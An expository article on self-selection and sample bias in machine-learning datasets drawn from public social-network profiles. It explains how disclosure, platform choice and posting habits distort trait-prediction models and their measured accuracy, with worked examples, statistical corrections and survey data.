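# Self-selection and sample bias in datasets built from public social-network profiles

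## How a public profile becomes a training example

An attribute-prediction model infers a personal trait, such as political orientation, from what a person posts or how the person looks. Researchers have built such models for traits such as gender, age, income, personality, sexual orientation and depression, and have trained many of them on public social-network profiles. The people in these datasets largely put themselves there by joining a platform, leaving their profiles open to strangers and, in many datasets, stating the trait that the model is supposed to infer. Researchers call this self-selection. People who announce a trait may write and behave differently from people who have the trait and keep quiet about it, so a model that works well on the first group may work badly on the second.

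### Inputs and labels

To build a model, a researcher needs an input and a label for each person. The input can be posts, photographs, pages the person has "liked", or network ties such as friends and followed accounts. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017) reviews about a decade of this work and describes models that used each of these inputs, alone or together. Text was the most common. The label is what the program learns to predict, such as the person's party, age or diagnosis, as far as the researcher can determine it. Training adjusts the program until its guesses fit the labels. To test the program, the researcher counts how often it guesses correctly for labelled people who were left out of training. In the usual design, both steps use only people with labels, so people without labels affect neither the model nor its measured accuracy.

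Some labels come from profile fields or from short tags that users attach to their names, which Reddit calls flairs. Others come from statements in posts, such as "I was diagnosed with depression last year". When users do not state a trait, a researcher may infer it from the groups they belong to or the accounts they follow. The result is a proxy label, which stands in for the true trait. For example, following a party's account may be used in place of a reported vote. Human annotators can also read a profile and judge, though some traits are easier to judge than others. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019), a survey of biases in research on online behaviour, gives the example that annotators are more likely to judge gender correctly than age.

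The remaining source of labels is a questionnaire. As Phillips and colleagues pointed out, only trained professionals can diagnose mental health conditions, so researchers often rely on users who volunteer to fill in a survey of symptoms. The survey gives a more reliable label than a remark in a post, but it again introduces self-selection, since people who agree to answer may differ from those who do not.

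### Where people drop out

People choose which platforms to join, and their choices correlate with age, gender, race, income and internet skill. Researchers then narrow the sample further by choosing a platform to study, and their choices have changed over time. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to the International Conference on Web and Social Media for platform names. The proportion naming Twitter fell from 45.7 percent in 2012–2016 to 24.8 percent in 2022–2026, while the proportion naming Reddit rose from 1.2 to 15.4 percent. A result about Twitter users in 2013 and a result about Reddit users in 2025 therefore concern different populations, even if both papers use the term "social media users".

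The account must also be public. The platform sets a default, which the user can change, and decides which parts of a public account outsiders can read. Users can also remove material later. Olteanu and colleagues cite a study of tweets from one week in 2013, which found that users later deleted about 2.4 percent of the tweets and that about half of the users deleted at least one.

Then the person has to post something. Many people read but never write, so they leave little to analyse. *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), a study of belonging, trust and well-being across European regions, used the whole stream of tweets that carried a location. This avoids the selection involved in a special survey or a single topic, but people who voice their satisfaction or discontent in public may still differ from those who stay silent. The study therefore treats its figures as measures of what people expressed,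 not as estimates of what the population felt. People who post also shape how they present themselves by choosing their wording, their pose and which photograph to upload.

Users also choose whether to disclose the trait where a collector can read it, and requiring disclosure can exclude nearly everyone. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) drew on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Of its 2,441,511 users, 105,376 (about 4 percent) had stated their age and gender in a usable way. The researchers took these details from posts, so the 1,720,007 users who only commented could not be included. Among users who both posted and commented, those who had stated their age and gender were slightly more active than the rest. Activity is one of the few things a researcher can compare between the two groups, and similar activity is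 weak evidence that they also resemble each other in opinions or style.

Labeling some traits requires more than a user's willingness to share. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) took personality labels from Reddit flairs and from test scores that users reported in comments. To be included, a person had to know the tests and display or report a result. Disclosure can also depend on the trait itself. Phillips and colleagues describe a model whose builders took users' ages from tweets wishing them a happy birthday. Friends rarely mention an older person's exact age, and the model performed well only for users aged 14 to 22.

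After that, the collector has to find the profile, which depends on the access the platform gives and the search terms the researcher picks. Twitter's widely used data interfaces gave researchers at most 1 percent of its content, and platforms often don't explain how they draw such samples. The search terms add their own bias. Searching by location favours people in large cities, and searching by hashtag misses people who discuss the subject without the tag.

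Finally, researchers apply their own filters, such as requiring a minimum amount of text or removing accounts that look automated. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), a study of programs that work out who wrote a text, required at least 6,280 words of English comments from each author. That left mainly long-term Reddit users. It also favoured people with strong English, which is a drawback in a study that compares authors by native language. Researchers can change and report their filters and search terms, but they can only try to measure or correct for the effects of earlier decisions by users and platforms.

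### The volunteers on LinkedIn

Phillips and colleagues illustrated the problem with a model of people's willingness to volunteer, which was intended to help charities find recruits through social networks. They objected that the training data came from LinkedIn users who had included "volunteer" in their profiles, so such a model finds "volunteers who choose to self-identify themselves as such".

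For *Volunteerism Tendency Prediction via Harvesting Multiple Social Networks*, Song, Ming and colleagues (2016) started with About.me, a site where people list their accounts on other networks. They found 4,151 candidates there by searching for "volunteer" and another 1,867 by random selection. They added users of the question-and-answer site Quora and kept only people who displayed accounts on Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn. Three annotators then helped to label the candidates from their LinkedIn profiles. People whose profiles mentioned volunteer work were labelled "volunteers" and everyone else "nonvolunteers", which gave 1,425 volunteers and 4,011 nonvolunteers. The reviewers' account is not quite right in adding all these users' LinkedIn connections to the training set, because the researchers had no access to those connections.

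The objection still applies after the correction, because the label still records whether a person listed volunteer work. Song and colleagues acknowledged that people who list none may do some anyway, but took the omission as a sign of limited interest. Their own comparison gives reason to doubt this, because the labelled volunteers had fuller LinkedIn profiles in every section examined. For example, 92 percent gave their education, compared with 80 percent of the others, and 22 percent listed honours, compared with 10 percent. Song and colleagues attributed this to the self-confidence and openness of volunteers. A more mundane explanation is that people who fill in every section of a profile also fill in the one for volunteer work. The data cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, since nobody asked the users whether they volunteered.

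The model relied on more than the profile text that supplied its labels. *Multiple Social Network Learning and Its Application in Volunteerism Tendency Prediction* (Song, Nie and colleagues, 2015), a companion paper on the same data, kept the two LinkedIn sections that supplied the labels out of the inputs. The 2016 model also did almost as well with Twitter and Facebook alone as with all three networks. It had therefore picked up real regularities in how these people behave online, but its accuracy score doesn't show whether they are regularities of volunteers or of people who advertise their volunteering.

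### Terms for judging a model

The target population is the people that a study, or a user of the model, wants to draw conclusions about. For a charity looking for recruits online, it is everyone on the networks it searches, including volunteers who never say they volunteer.

Precision is the share of people a model flags who actually have the trait. Song and colleagues reported a precision of 87 percent, so 87 of every 100 people their model flagged carried the volunteer label.

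The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait. In the volunteer study, it was 56 percent among the test users because the researchers had used only some of their nonvolunteers. They thought the share among all social-media users was probably well under 20 percent. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The model found 90 percent of the labelled volunteers, which together with its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the nonvolunteers. If the error rates stayed the same but the base rate were 10 percent, only about 37 of every 100 flagged people would be volunteers.

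AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Phillips and colleagues list a Twitter model with an AUC of 0.83 for telling users over 25 from younger ones, so it would correctly order about 83 of 100 random pairs of one older and one younger user. Unlike precision, AUC does not change just because the trait becomes rarer, but it can change when the people with the trait differ from those in the test.

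### Three errors that look alike

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a result in the dataset and the result in the target population, caused by how people entered the dataset. A volunteer with no public Facebook account is missing from the volunteer study, and if such volunteers behave differently online, the study's results will be inaccurate for them. Labelling error affects people who are in the dataset. Someone who helps at a food bank every week but leaves it off LinkedIn is wrongly labelled as a non-volunteer. *TED-On* (2019), a framework that adapts the error accounting of survey research to online data, makes much the same distinction between errors of representation and errors of measurement.

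Selection bias and labelling error are easy to confuse because both can arise when people leave something off their profiles. A study that includes only people who state a party has selection bias because it excludes everyone who doesn't state one. If researchers instead keep the people who say nothing and count their silence as a "no", as in the volunteer study, the result is labelling error. Annotating the same profiles more carefully would not fix either problem.

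Confounding occurs when a third factor, such as age or photo lighting, produces a link between a trait and a predictor. If the depressed users in a dataset are mostly students and the comparison users are mostly older, a model could score well by detecting talk of exams rather than signs of depression. Researchers can guard against this by choosing comparison users of similar age and background, but *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review of the available datasets, found that researchers using social-media data rarely do. Confounding can occur even in a perfectly representative sample with perfect labels. It can also come from selection, when people with and without the trait enter the dataset by different routes. In the volunteer study, researchers searched for the word "volunteer" only on About.me, so a habit that distinguishes About.me users from Quora users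 could have been mistaken for a sign of volunteering.

Research on public profiles has to establish who is missing from the data, how their absence affects the model and its measured accuracy, and which study designs help. One such design is the transfer test, in which researchers test a model on people who entered the data by a different route from those it was trained on. Another is reweighting, which counts some people more than others so that the sample matches the target population on chosen characteristics. Researchers can also recruit people first, ask them about the trait, and only then look at their profiles. This removes the need for public disclosure, but people still choose whether to take part.

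## What selection does to a model and to its measured accuracy

The estimates of a model trained on people who chose to be in the dataset describe those people. A formula from probability theory shows how far the estimates can be from the true values for the target population.

### The odds formula

Let x be a person's features, such as the words they use or how they look in a photograph. Let y be 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for people who don't, and let S be 1 for people in the dataset. P(y=1 | x) is the probability that someone with features x has the trait. The odds are that probability divided by the probability of not having the trait, so a probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3.

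Among people in the dataset, Bayes' rule gives one line for those with the trait and one for those without:

P(y=1 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, y=1) × P(y=1 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

P(y=0 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, y=0) × P(y=0 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(S=1 | x) and leaves

odds(y=1 | x, S=1) = odds(y=1 | x) × P(S=1 | x, y=1) / P(S=1 | x, y=0).

The model learns the left side of the equation, but its user wants the odds in the population, the first term on the right. The remaining fraction, the selection ratio, is the chance that a trait holder with features x enters the dataset, divided by the chance for someone with the same features who lacks the trait. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of discrimination in training data, proves a version of the equation in which this ratio is a single number for each social group.

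The formula assumes very little, but it does require everyone to have some chance of entering the dataset. If trait holders with certain features never disclose the trait, the dataset contains no information about them, and no calculation can recover it.

### Selection on features, on the trait, or on both

Suppose heavy posters are more likely to enter the dataset, and equally so whether or not they have the trait. Selection then depends only on x, the selection ratio is 1, and the model can learn the right odds. This holds only if x includes everything that affects selection. If age affects both who enters the dataset and who has the trait, and x does not include age, the ratio is generally not 1.

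Measured accuracy can be wrong even when the odds are right, because the dataset may overrepresent people who are easy to classify. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example from health surveys. A model that predicted diabetes from age and body-mass index had an AUC of 0.743 among the 5,752 people in the sample. Weighting those people to represent the population raised the same model's AUC to 0.775.

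Selection can also depend on y alone, as when trait holders enter at one rate and everyone else at another, whatever their features. The selection ratio is then constant and multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. This makes the model's probabilities wrong, but it still ranks people in the right order, and the AUC doesn't change. The odds ratio, which divides the odds for people who have a feature by the odds for people who lack it, also stays the same. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, where they compare patients who have a rare disease with a similar number of healthy people.

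If selection depends on both the features and the trait, the selection ratio can differ from one value of x to another. Selection changes the odds ratios, and with them which features look informative, only when this ratio varies. For example, a feature that makes trait holders more likely to disclose, but has no such effect on other people, will look more informative than it is. If a feature doubles the chance of entry both for people with the trait and for people without it, the doubling cancels out and the selection ratio stays the same.

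### Disclosure as a collider

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Looking only at cases where the effect has a certain value can create a link between its causes, and statisticians call this collider bias. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains it with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows the other shows heads. The coins are therefore related among tosses that ring the bell.

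In a dataset of public profiles, whether a person discloses a trait depends on whether they have it, and may also depend on a visible cue. One suggestion, for instance, is that people whom others already recognise as gay are more likely to come out. A collector who includes only people who disclosed has conditioned on a common effect of the cue and the trait, which can make the two appear more closely related than they are.

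Munafò and colleagues simulated a population of 9 million people, of whom about 500,000 joined a study. They gave each person a genetic score, a characteristic that the score partly predicted, and an outcome unrelated to both. The characteristic and the outcome each made people less likely to take part. When these effects were fairly strong and the score explained 4 percent of the variation in the characteristic, all 100 simulated studies found a statistically significant link between score and outcome, although none existed. When the effects were weak, 9 of 100 did, against the 5 expected by chance. The false links were very small, but the samples were large enough to make them look certain.

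Their real example is weaker evidence. In a long-running study of families in south-west England, a genetic score for smoking had no relation to whether mothers had a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a sub-study of mothers and children who had given DNA at several visits, the odds ratio was 1.20. Smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study and graduates more likely, so collider bias would raise the odds ratio. But the estimate comes from 791 people and its confidence interval starts at 1.02, so chance could also explain it.

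### A worked example

A hypothetical population shows how the same process affects a model. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 have a trait. A visible cue appears in 30 percent of the people with the trait and 10 percent of those without it. Among people with the trait, 60 percent of those with the cue and 20 percent of those without it disclose the trait and so enter the dataset. Half of the people without the trait enter the dataset, whether or not they have the cue.

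Of the 300 trait holders with the cue, 180 disclose, as do 140 of the 700 without it. The dataset therefore contains 320 trait holders, and 56 percent of them have the cue. It also contains 4,500 people without the trait, of whom 10 percent have the cue, just as in the population.

The model flags people who have the cue. Its AUC is based on random pairs of one person with the trait and one without. The model is right about a pair if only the person with the trait has the cue, wrong if only the other person has it, and gets half credit if both or neither do. The AUC is therefore 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of the two groups that have the cue. In the whole population, 30% of people with the trait and 10% of those without it have the cue, so the AUC is 0.5 + (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.60.

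| Trait holders compared with people without the trait | Number | With the cue | Share with the cue | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trait holders | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Those who disclosed (the dataset) | 320 | 180 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Those who did not disclose | 680 | 120 | 18% | 0.54 |

A researcher who had only the dataset would report an AUC of 0.73. But the model is barely better than guessing on trait holders who did not disclose the trait, and they make up more than two thirds of all trait holders. Testing on held-out profiles would not reveal this problem, because those profiles would have been selected in the same way.

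The odds formula accounts for the gap. In the population, the odds of having the trait are 300 to 900 for people with the cue and 700 to 8,100 for people without it, an odds ratio of about 3.9. The selection ratio is 0.6/0.5 with the cue and 0.2/0.5 without it. The first is three times the second, so the odds ratio in the dataset is about 11.6, three times the population value.

Small changes to the example can change the size and even the direction of the error in the AUC, and nobody can tell the direction from the dataset alone. If the cue were unrelated to the trait, and 10 percent of each group had it, the same disclosure rates would still produce an AUC of 0.575 in the dataset. Among trait holders who did not disclose, the AUC would be 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. If the rates of 60 and 20 percent also applied to people without the trait, selection would depend on the cue alone.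 The model would learn the correct odds, but its AUC would still be too high, at 0.66. If people *without* the cue were the ones who disclosed at 60 percent, the AUC in the dataset would be too low, at 0.51.

### What a balanced test hides

Researchers often build datasets in which half the people have the trait. This is deliberate selection on the trait, so it doesn't change the AUC but inflates precision, as in the volunteer study.

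A model with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity flags 80 percent of people who have a trait and 20 percent of people who don't. In a test on 500 people with the trait and 500 without, it flags 400 who have the trait and 100 who don't, so its precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait, is 80 percent. Among 1,000 people of whom 7 percent have the trait, it flags 56 of the 70 who have it and 186 of the 930 who don't, so its precision is about 23 percent. Its accuracy is 80 percent in both settings, so a report that gives only accuracy would not show the difference. At the lower base rate, a program that flagged nobody would be 93 percent accurate.

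When selection depends only on the trait, knowing the true base rate is enough to correct the model's probabilities. To get equal groups from a population with a base rate of 7 percent, a collector must keep trait holders at about 13 times the rate of other people. Dividing the model's odds by 13.3 corrects for this, so a predicted probability of 50 percent becomes 7 percent.

Correcting for the base rate is not enough if disclosure also depended on the features. In the worked example, the cue would have a precision of 85 percent in a balanced version of the dataset. Adjusting to the true base rate of 10 percent lowers this to about 38 percent, but the precision in the population is 25 percent. The remaining error comes from the sensitivity, which is 56 percent among people who disclosed and 30 percent among all trait holders.

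### Why more profiles do not cure selection

A larger dataset reduces random error, so researchers may hope that millions of profiles will make up for the way people entered. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why this hope is usually mistaken. The error of a sample average is exactly

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's value and whether that person is in the sample. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample if the recorded values are correct.

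In a random sample, ρ is close to zero, and it gets closer as the population grows. Without random sampling, it can be further from zero, and even a value that looks negligible can make estimates much less accurate. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that value, answers from 1 percent of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. ρ cannot be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in it has been selected. Meng could estimate it only because the true result was known after the election.

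A model's measured accuracy is also a sample average, in which each test person counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70 percent of a platform's 10 million users, and a researcher tests it on 100,000 of them. If being in the test has a correlation of just 0.01 with being classified correctly, the measured accuracy will be about 74.6 percent, though the usual margin of error would be only 0.3 points either way. The test would include 1.07 percent of the people the model gets right and 0.85 percent of those it gets wrong. Collecting twice as many profiles by the same route would double both rates and leave the measured accuracy unchanged.

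Statisticians had a rare chance to check such errors against official records when surveys asked about Covid-19 vaccination. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three American surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos survey had only about 1,000 responses per round, but it was off by 4.2 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than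 10 people.

The small survey recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by almost 20 points. Its operators did not weight for education, but the Census Bureau weighted its own survey for both education and race. That survey was still badly wrong, so the people who answered must have differed from the rest in other ways.

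The designers of one of the criticised surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Meng's framework ignores sources of error other than biased sampling, and that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. They have a point, because the calculation would count false reports of vaccination as a defect in who answered. But the large surveys' estimates were still wrong, whatever the cause. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar pattern in India, with an average error of 37 percent in a survey with a typical size of 25,000 and 14 percent in one of 2,700.

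### Heckman's selection model

If selection cannot be avoided, a researcher can try to model it. The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known method for studying wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to profiles, Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, would use two equations, one for the trait and one for disclosure:

trait score = b·x + u

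tendency to disclose = c·z + v

The score could be a personality test result. The features z affect disclosure, b and c are weights to estimate, and u and v stand for everything the features leave out. A person discloses if the tendency is above zero. If u and v are correlated, people who disclose have unusual values of u, and the effect of x estimated by an ordinary regression on their scores includes part of this difference.

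Heckman showed that if u and v follow a joint normal distribution, the average score among people who disclose is b·x plus a constant times a known function of c·z. This function, the inverse Mills ratio, is large for people unlikely to disclose and close to zero for people almost certain to. The researcher first estimates each person's chance of disclosing, then computes the function and adds it to the regression as an extra variable. For a trait that is either present or absent, *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) describes a version called the bivariate probit, which replaces the equation for the trait score with a second yes-or-no equation.

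To estimate the chance of disclosure, the method needs information about people who did not disclose. A collector who downloads every profile on a forum has this information, but one who searches only for self-declared members of a group does not. The method also works much better with a variable that affects disclosure but not the trait, such as whether the platform had asked a user, chosen at random, to complete their profile. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution, which is hard to confirm from the data.

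Heckman found that, in his data on married women, selection made an important difference to estimates of how much they worked but little difference to estimates of their hourly wages. Missing people can therefore bias some estimates from a dataset much more than others.

### When the population relationship can be recovered

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows when a researcher can recover P(y | x), the probability of a trait y given features x, from the selected data alone, without assuming a particular distribution. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others and which ones affect S, entry into the dataset. The paper proves that P(y | x) can be recovered if and only if y and S are independent given x, meaning that among people with the same features, those with the trait are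 as likely to enter the dataset as those without it. If this condition fails, no method can recover P(y | x) without further assumptions, however much data it has.

This is consistent with Heckman's work, because his equations are further assumptions of this kind. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) applies the result to his example of women's employment and concludes that the selection cannot be corrected without assuming a form for the equations.

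Data from outside the selected sample can also help. Suppose that older people disclose less and are also more likely to have the trait, but that among people of the same age and features, disclosure is unrelated to the trait. A researcher can then estimate the relationship separately for each age c in the dataset and combine the results using the ages of people in the population:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S=1) × P(c | x), summed over all ages c.

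For this the researcher must know the ages of people in the dataset and, from an unselected source, how age varies with x in the population. Bareinboim and colleagues also cover the case where the base rate is known and selection depends only on the trait, for which the correction is the one described above for balanced datasets. If the base rate is unknown, the odds ratio may still be recoverable, and *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the exact condition for that.

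All these results require a correct diagram, and researchers can rarely check it from the selected data. For self-declared profiles, the diagram will usually need an arrow from the trait to disclosure, since only people with the trait can truthfully announce it. If the cue also affects disclosure, as in the worked example, the researcher would need to know more than the base rate and would have to estimate the disclosure rates from people recruited in some other way. Weighting each disclosing trait holder by 1/0.6 if they have the cue and by 1/0.2 if they don't would then restore the original 300 and 700.

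A more modest aim is to calculate how badly a model might do. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) presents a way to do this when researchers can observe only some of the causes of selection in the target population. The method weights the sample to match the population on those causes and assumes the worst about the others. In simulations with American health records, the model's true error was within the calculated limit in 97 percent of tasks, compared with 82 percent for the best alternative. The method requires population averages for every variable that might affect selection. It also assumes that, once all the causes of selection are accounted for, the outcome has no effect on who enters the dataset. People who enter by announcing the trait being predicted violate that assumption, so the calculated limit could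 be too low for them.

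## Surveys of who posts in public and who does not

A person's chance of entering a dataset of public profiles depends on whether they have an account, post publicly, and disclose the trait being studied. Surveys and official records give some figures for each of these, though most concern the United States and Twitter (renamed X in 2023).

### Having an account

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports on a survey of 5,022 US adults. Pew reached them through a random sample of home addresses between February and June 2025. Of these adults, 84 percent used YouTube, 71 percent Facebook, 50 percent Instagram, 37 percent TikTok and 26 percent Reddit. Pew asked about use, which is a broader measure than having an account because anyone can watch YouTube without one.

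The platforms attract different people. Eighty percent of adults under 30 used Instagram, compared with only 19 percent of those aged 65 and over, while a majority of every age group used Facebook. About four in ten college graduates used Reddit, compared with 15 percent of people with a high school diploma or less. Women were more likely than men to use Instagram (55 percent against 44), and men were more likely to use X and Reddit. Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to use Instagram (62 percent against 45).

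The political make-up of a platform can change within two years. In 2023, 26 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans used X. By 2025, 19 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans did. Researchers who collected X profiles the same way in both years would have drawn on different mixtures of people.

Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used data from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US citizens that interviewed 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election. The share using no platform rose by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those aged 18 to 29, but barely changed among those aged 30 to 64. The average number of platforms per person fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.61, partly because the share of people who use many platforms grew a little.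 Törnberg also found that Facebook and YouTube had lost users, whereas Pew describes both as stable. The two surveys cover different years, and Pew includes non-citizens.

Older surveys found similar political differences between users and everyone else. When Pew surveyed 2,791 adult Twitter users in late 2018, 36 percent were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans, compared with 30 percent and 26 percent of all US adults. According to Inquirer Technology's *Twitter users in US younger, better educated than general public*, 14 percent of the users and 25 percent of all adults called themselves "very conservative", but similar shares of both groups called themselves "very liberal". In Britain, Mellon and Prosser (2017) used a nationally representative sample and found, according to *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, that Twitter and Facebook users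 were younger, better educated and more liberal than voters at large, and paid more attention to politics.

### Personality and a Facebook app

People with and without an account differ much less in personality than in age or party, at least among young Italians. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2020), in *Traditional versus Facebook-based surveys*, used a representative panel of people who were 18 to 33 when the panel began. After removing careless answers, they had 4,239 completed online surveys of moral values and the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. Only 357 of the respondents had no Facebook profile.

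The effect size in this comparison is the chance that a random person from one group outscores a random person from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. People with a profile scored higher on extraversion, with an effect size of 0.135. Extraversion scores alone would therefore predict who was on Facebook with an AUC of about 0.57. People with a profile were also slightly more open to experience and slightly less agreeable, conscientious and neurotic, with effect sizes from 0.07 to 0.09. All of these effects are negligible by a common convention, which sets the threshold at 0.147.

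About a year later, Kalimeri and colleagues emailed the whole group an invitation to use a Facebook app with the same questionnaires. Judging by their answers to the first survey, the 956 people who logged in closely resembled the 3,251 who did not. The article's text describes no significant differences in demographics or the Big Five, although its table marks a difference of 0.05 in neuroticism as significant. The largest difference in moral values was 0.14, for respect for authority, and the others were 0.06 or less.

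These results count against the assumption that any sample obtained through a social network must be badly skewed, but they concern recruitment through a platform, not public posting. A person with a locked profile who had never written a post could use the app as easily as anyone else, without showing anything to strangers. Everyone invited had also already completed a long survey, so people who dislike answering questions had dropped out before the comparison began.

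The people who used the app also rated themselves higher on authority and loyalty there than they had in the first survey. Kalimeri and colleagues thought Facebook's social character might explain this, but a year had passed between the two surveys. Such a change affects the labels in a dataset even if the sample is representative.

### Posting in public

Twitter accounts are public unless their owners choose to protect them (Keküllüoğlu, Vaniea and colleagues, 2022, *Twitter has a Binary Privacy Setting*). Many owners do not know which setting they have. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2021), 53 percent of US users said their profile was public. Pew then checked the profiles of users who had provided their account names and found that 89 percent were public. Even among those who had said their profile was private, or who were unsure, 83 percent had public profiles.

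Many people have a public Twitter profile by default and have not noticed, so the privacy setting is a weaker source of self-selection than one might expect. The 89 percent figure is probably too high for Twitter users in general, because people who gave Pew their account names were more likely than other users to say that their profile was public. Facebook is less public than Twitter, according to Pew Research Center's *How public and private Twitter users in the U.S. compare*, so a collector who takes only public material is likely to lose more people there.

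Twitter users differ sharply in how much they write. For Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), Wojcik and Hughes linked the answers of 2,791 users surveyed in 2018 to their accounts. The most active 10 percent wrote 80 percent of the tweets, or 36 times as many per person as the rest. The median user in the active group tweeted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the others. Women made up 65 percent of the active group and 48 percent of the others. In the previous 30 days, 42 percent of the active users had tweeted about politics, compared with 13 percent of the others.

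A later Pew analysis of 3,518 accounts found that tweeting was even more concentrated. According to VentureBeat's *Pew finds 69% of Twitter's most prolific users are Democrats* (2020), 10 percent of users wrote 92 percent of the tweets, and the median user posted once a month. Both analyses cover only people who let Pew link their survey answers to their accounts.

People who mostly read can easily post less text than researchers require. Someone who wrote two tweets a month, of about 50 words each, would need more than five years to produce the 6,280 words that *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* required.

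The way researchers collect tweets can exclude people who rarely or never post, even when the researchers set no minimum level of activity. *Partisan styles of self-presentation in U.S. Twitter bios* used a random selection of 1 million users who had at least one tweet in a 1 percent sample of public US tweets from August 2019. If every tweet has a 1 percent chance of being in such a sample, a person who writes 138 tweets in the month has a 75 percent chance of appearing, and a person who writes 2 has a 2 percent chance. Researchers can compensate by giving rare posters more weight, but this can't correct for people who posted nothing, because none of them are in the sample.

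Heavy posters also write less of what they post than their post counts suggest. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021) examined tweets from the most active quarter of users over three months in 2021. Only 14 percent were original posts, and 49 percent were retweets. A text model trained on everything in these accounts therefore learns partly from text that the users shared but did not write.

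### Who writes about politics

The people who write about politics on a platform can differ from its users as a whole. Twitter's users are younger than the general population, but Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022), based on a survey of 2,548 US users in May 2021, found that people aged 50 and over wrote 78 percent of all political tweets by US adults. A model that infers party from political tweets would therefore learn mostly from older people, unless its builders limited how much each person contributed.

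The partisan lean of posts can reverse in the same way. Törnberg weighted survey respondents by how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republican voters had a small lead in posts, although the platform's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats had kept visiting but had largely stopped posting. The size of this swing is less certain than its direction, because Törnberg converted answers such as "multiple times per day" into numbers of posts and a few frequent posters account for much of the weighted total.

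Respondents rated each party on a scale from cold to warm. Those with the largest gap between the two ratings, a measure political scientists call affective polarization, posted about politics most often on both Facebook and Twitter. Political posts therefore come disproportionately from committed partisans, whose writing may be easier to classify than that of people with mild preferences. If so, a party classifier would be more accurate on these posts than on posts by ordinary voters.

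Hughes, Stocking and colleagues found that relatively few users tweet at members of Congress and that those who do are more politically engaged than other users. A larger share of users follow or retweet members of Congress. A proxy label based on following will therefore cover more people than one based on what users write, though it may be a less accurate sign of what they believe.

Wojcik and Hughes also found that frequent and occasional tweeters differed only modestly in many of their attitudes, despite the large gap in how much they wrote. Pew Research Center presents the active group as distinct mainly in its share of women and its habit of tweeting about politics. The concentration of posting might therefore cause little bias in measuring traits unrelated to gender or political tweeting.

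### Stating a name, a place or a trait

Many people who post in public reveal little about themselves. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a guide to documenting data from online platforms, notes that many Twitter users are anonymous, use a pseudonym or leave out demographic details. This makes the platform's population hard to study. Precise locations are even rarer. *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020) cites a 2013 measurement that found geographic tags on 0.85 percent of tweets, and a study by Sloan and Morgan that found their use varies with gender, age, class and language.

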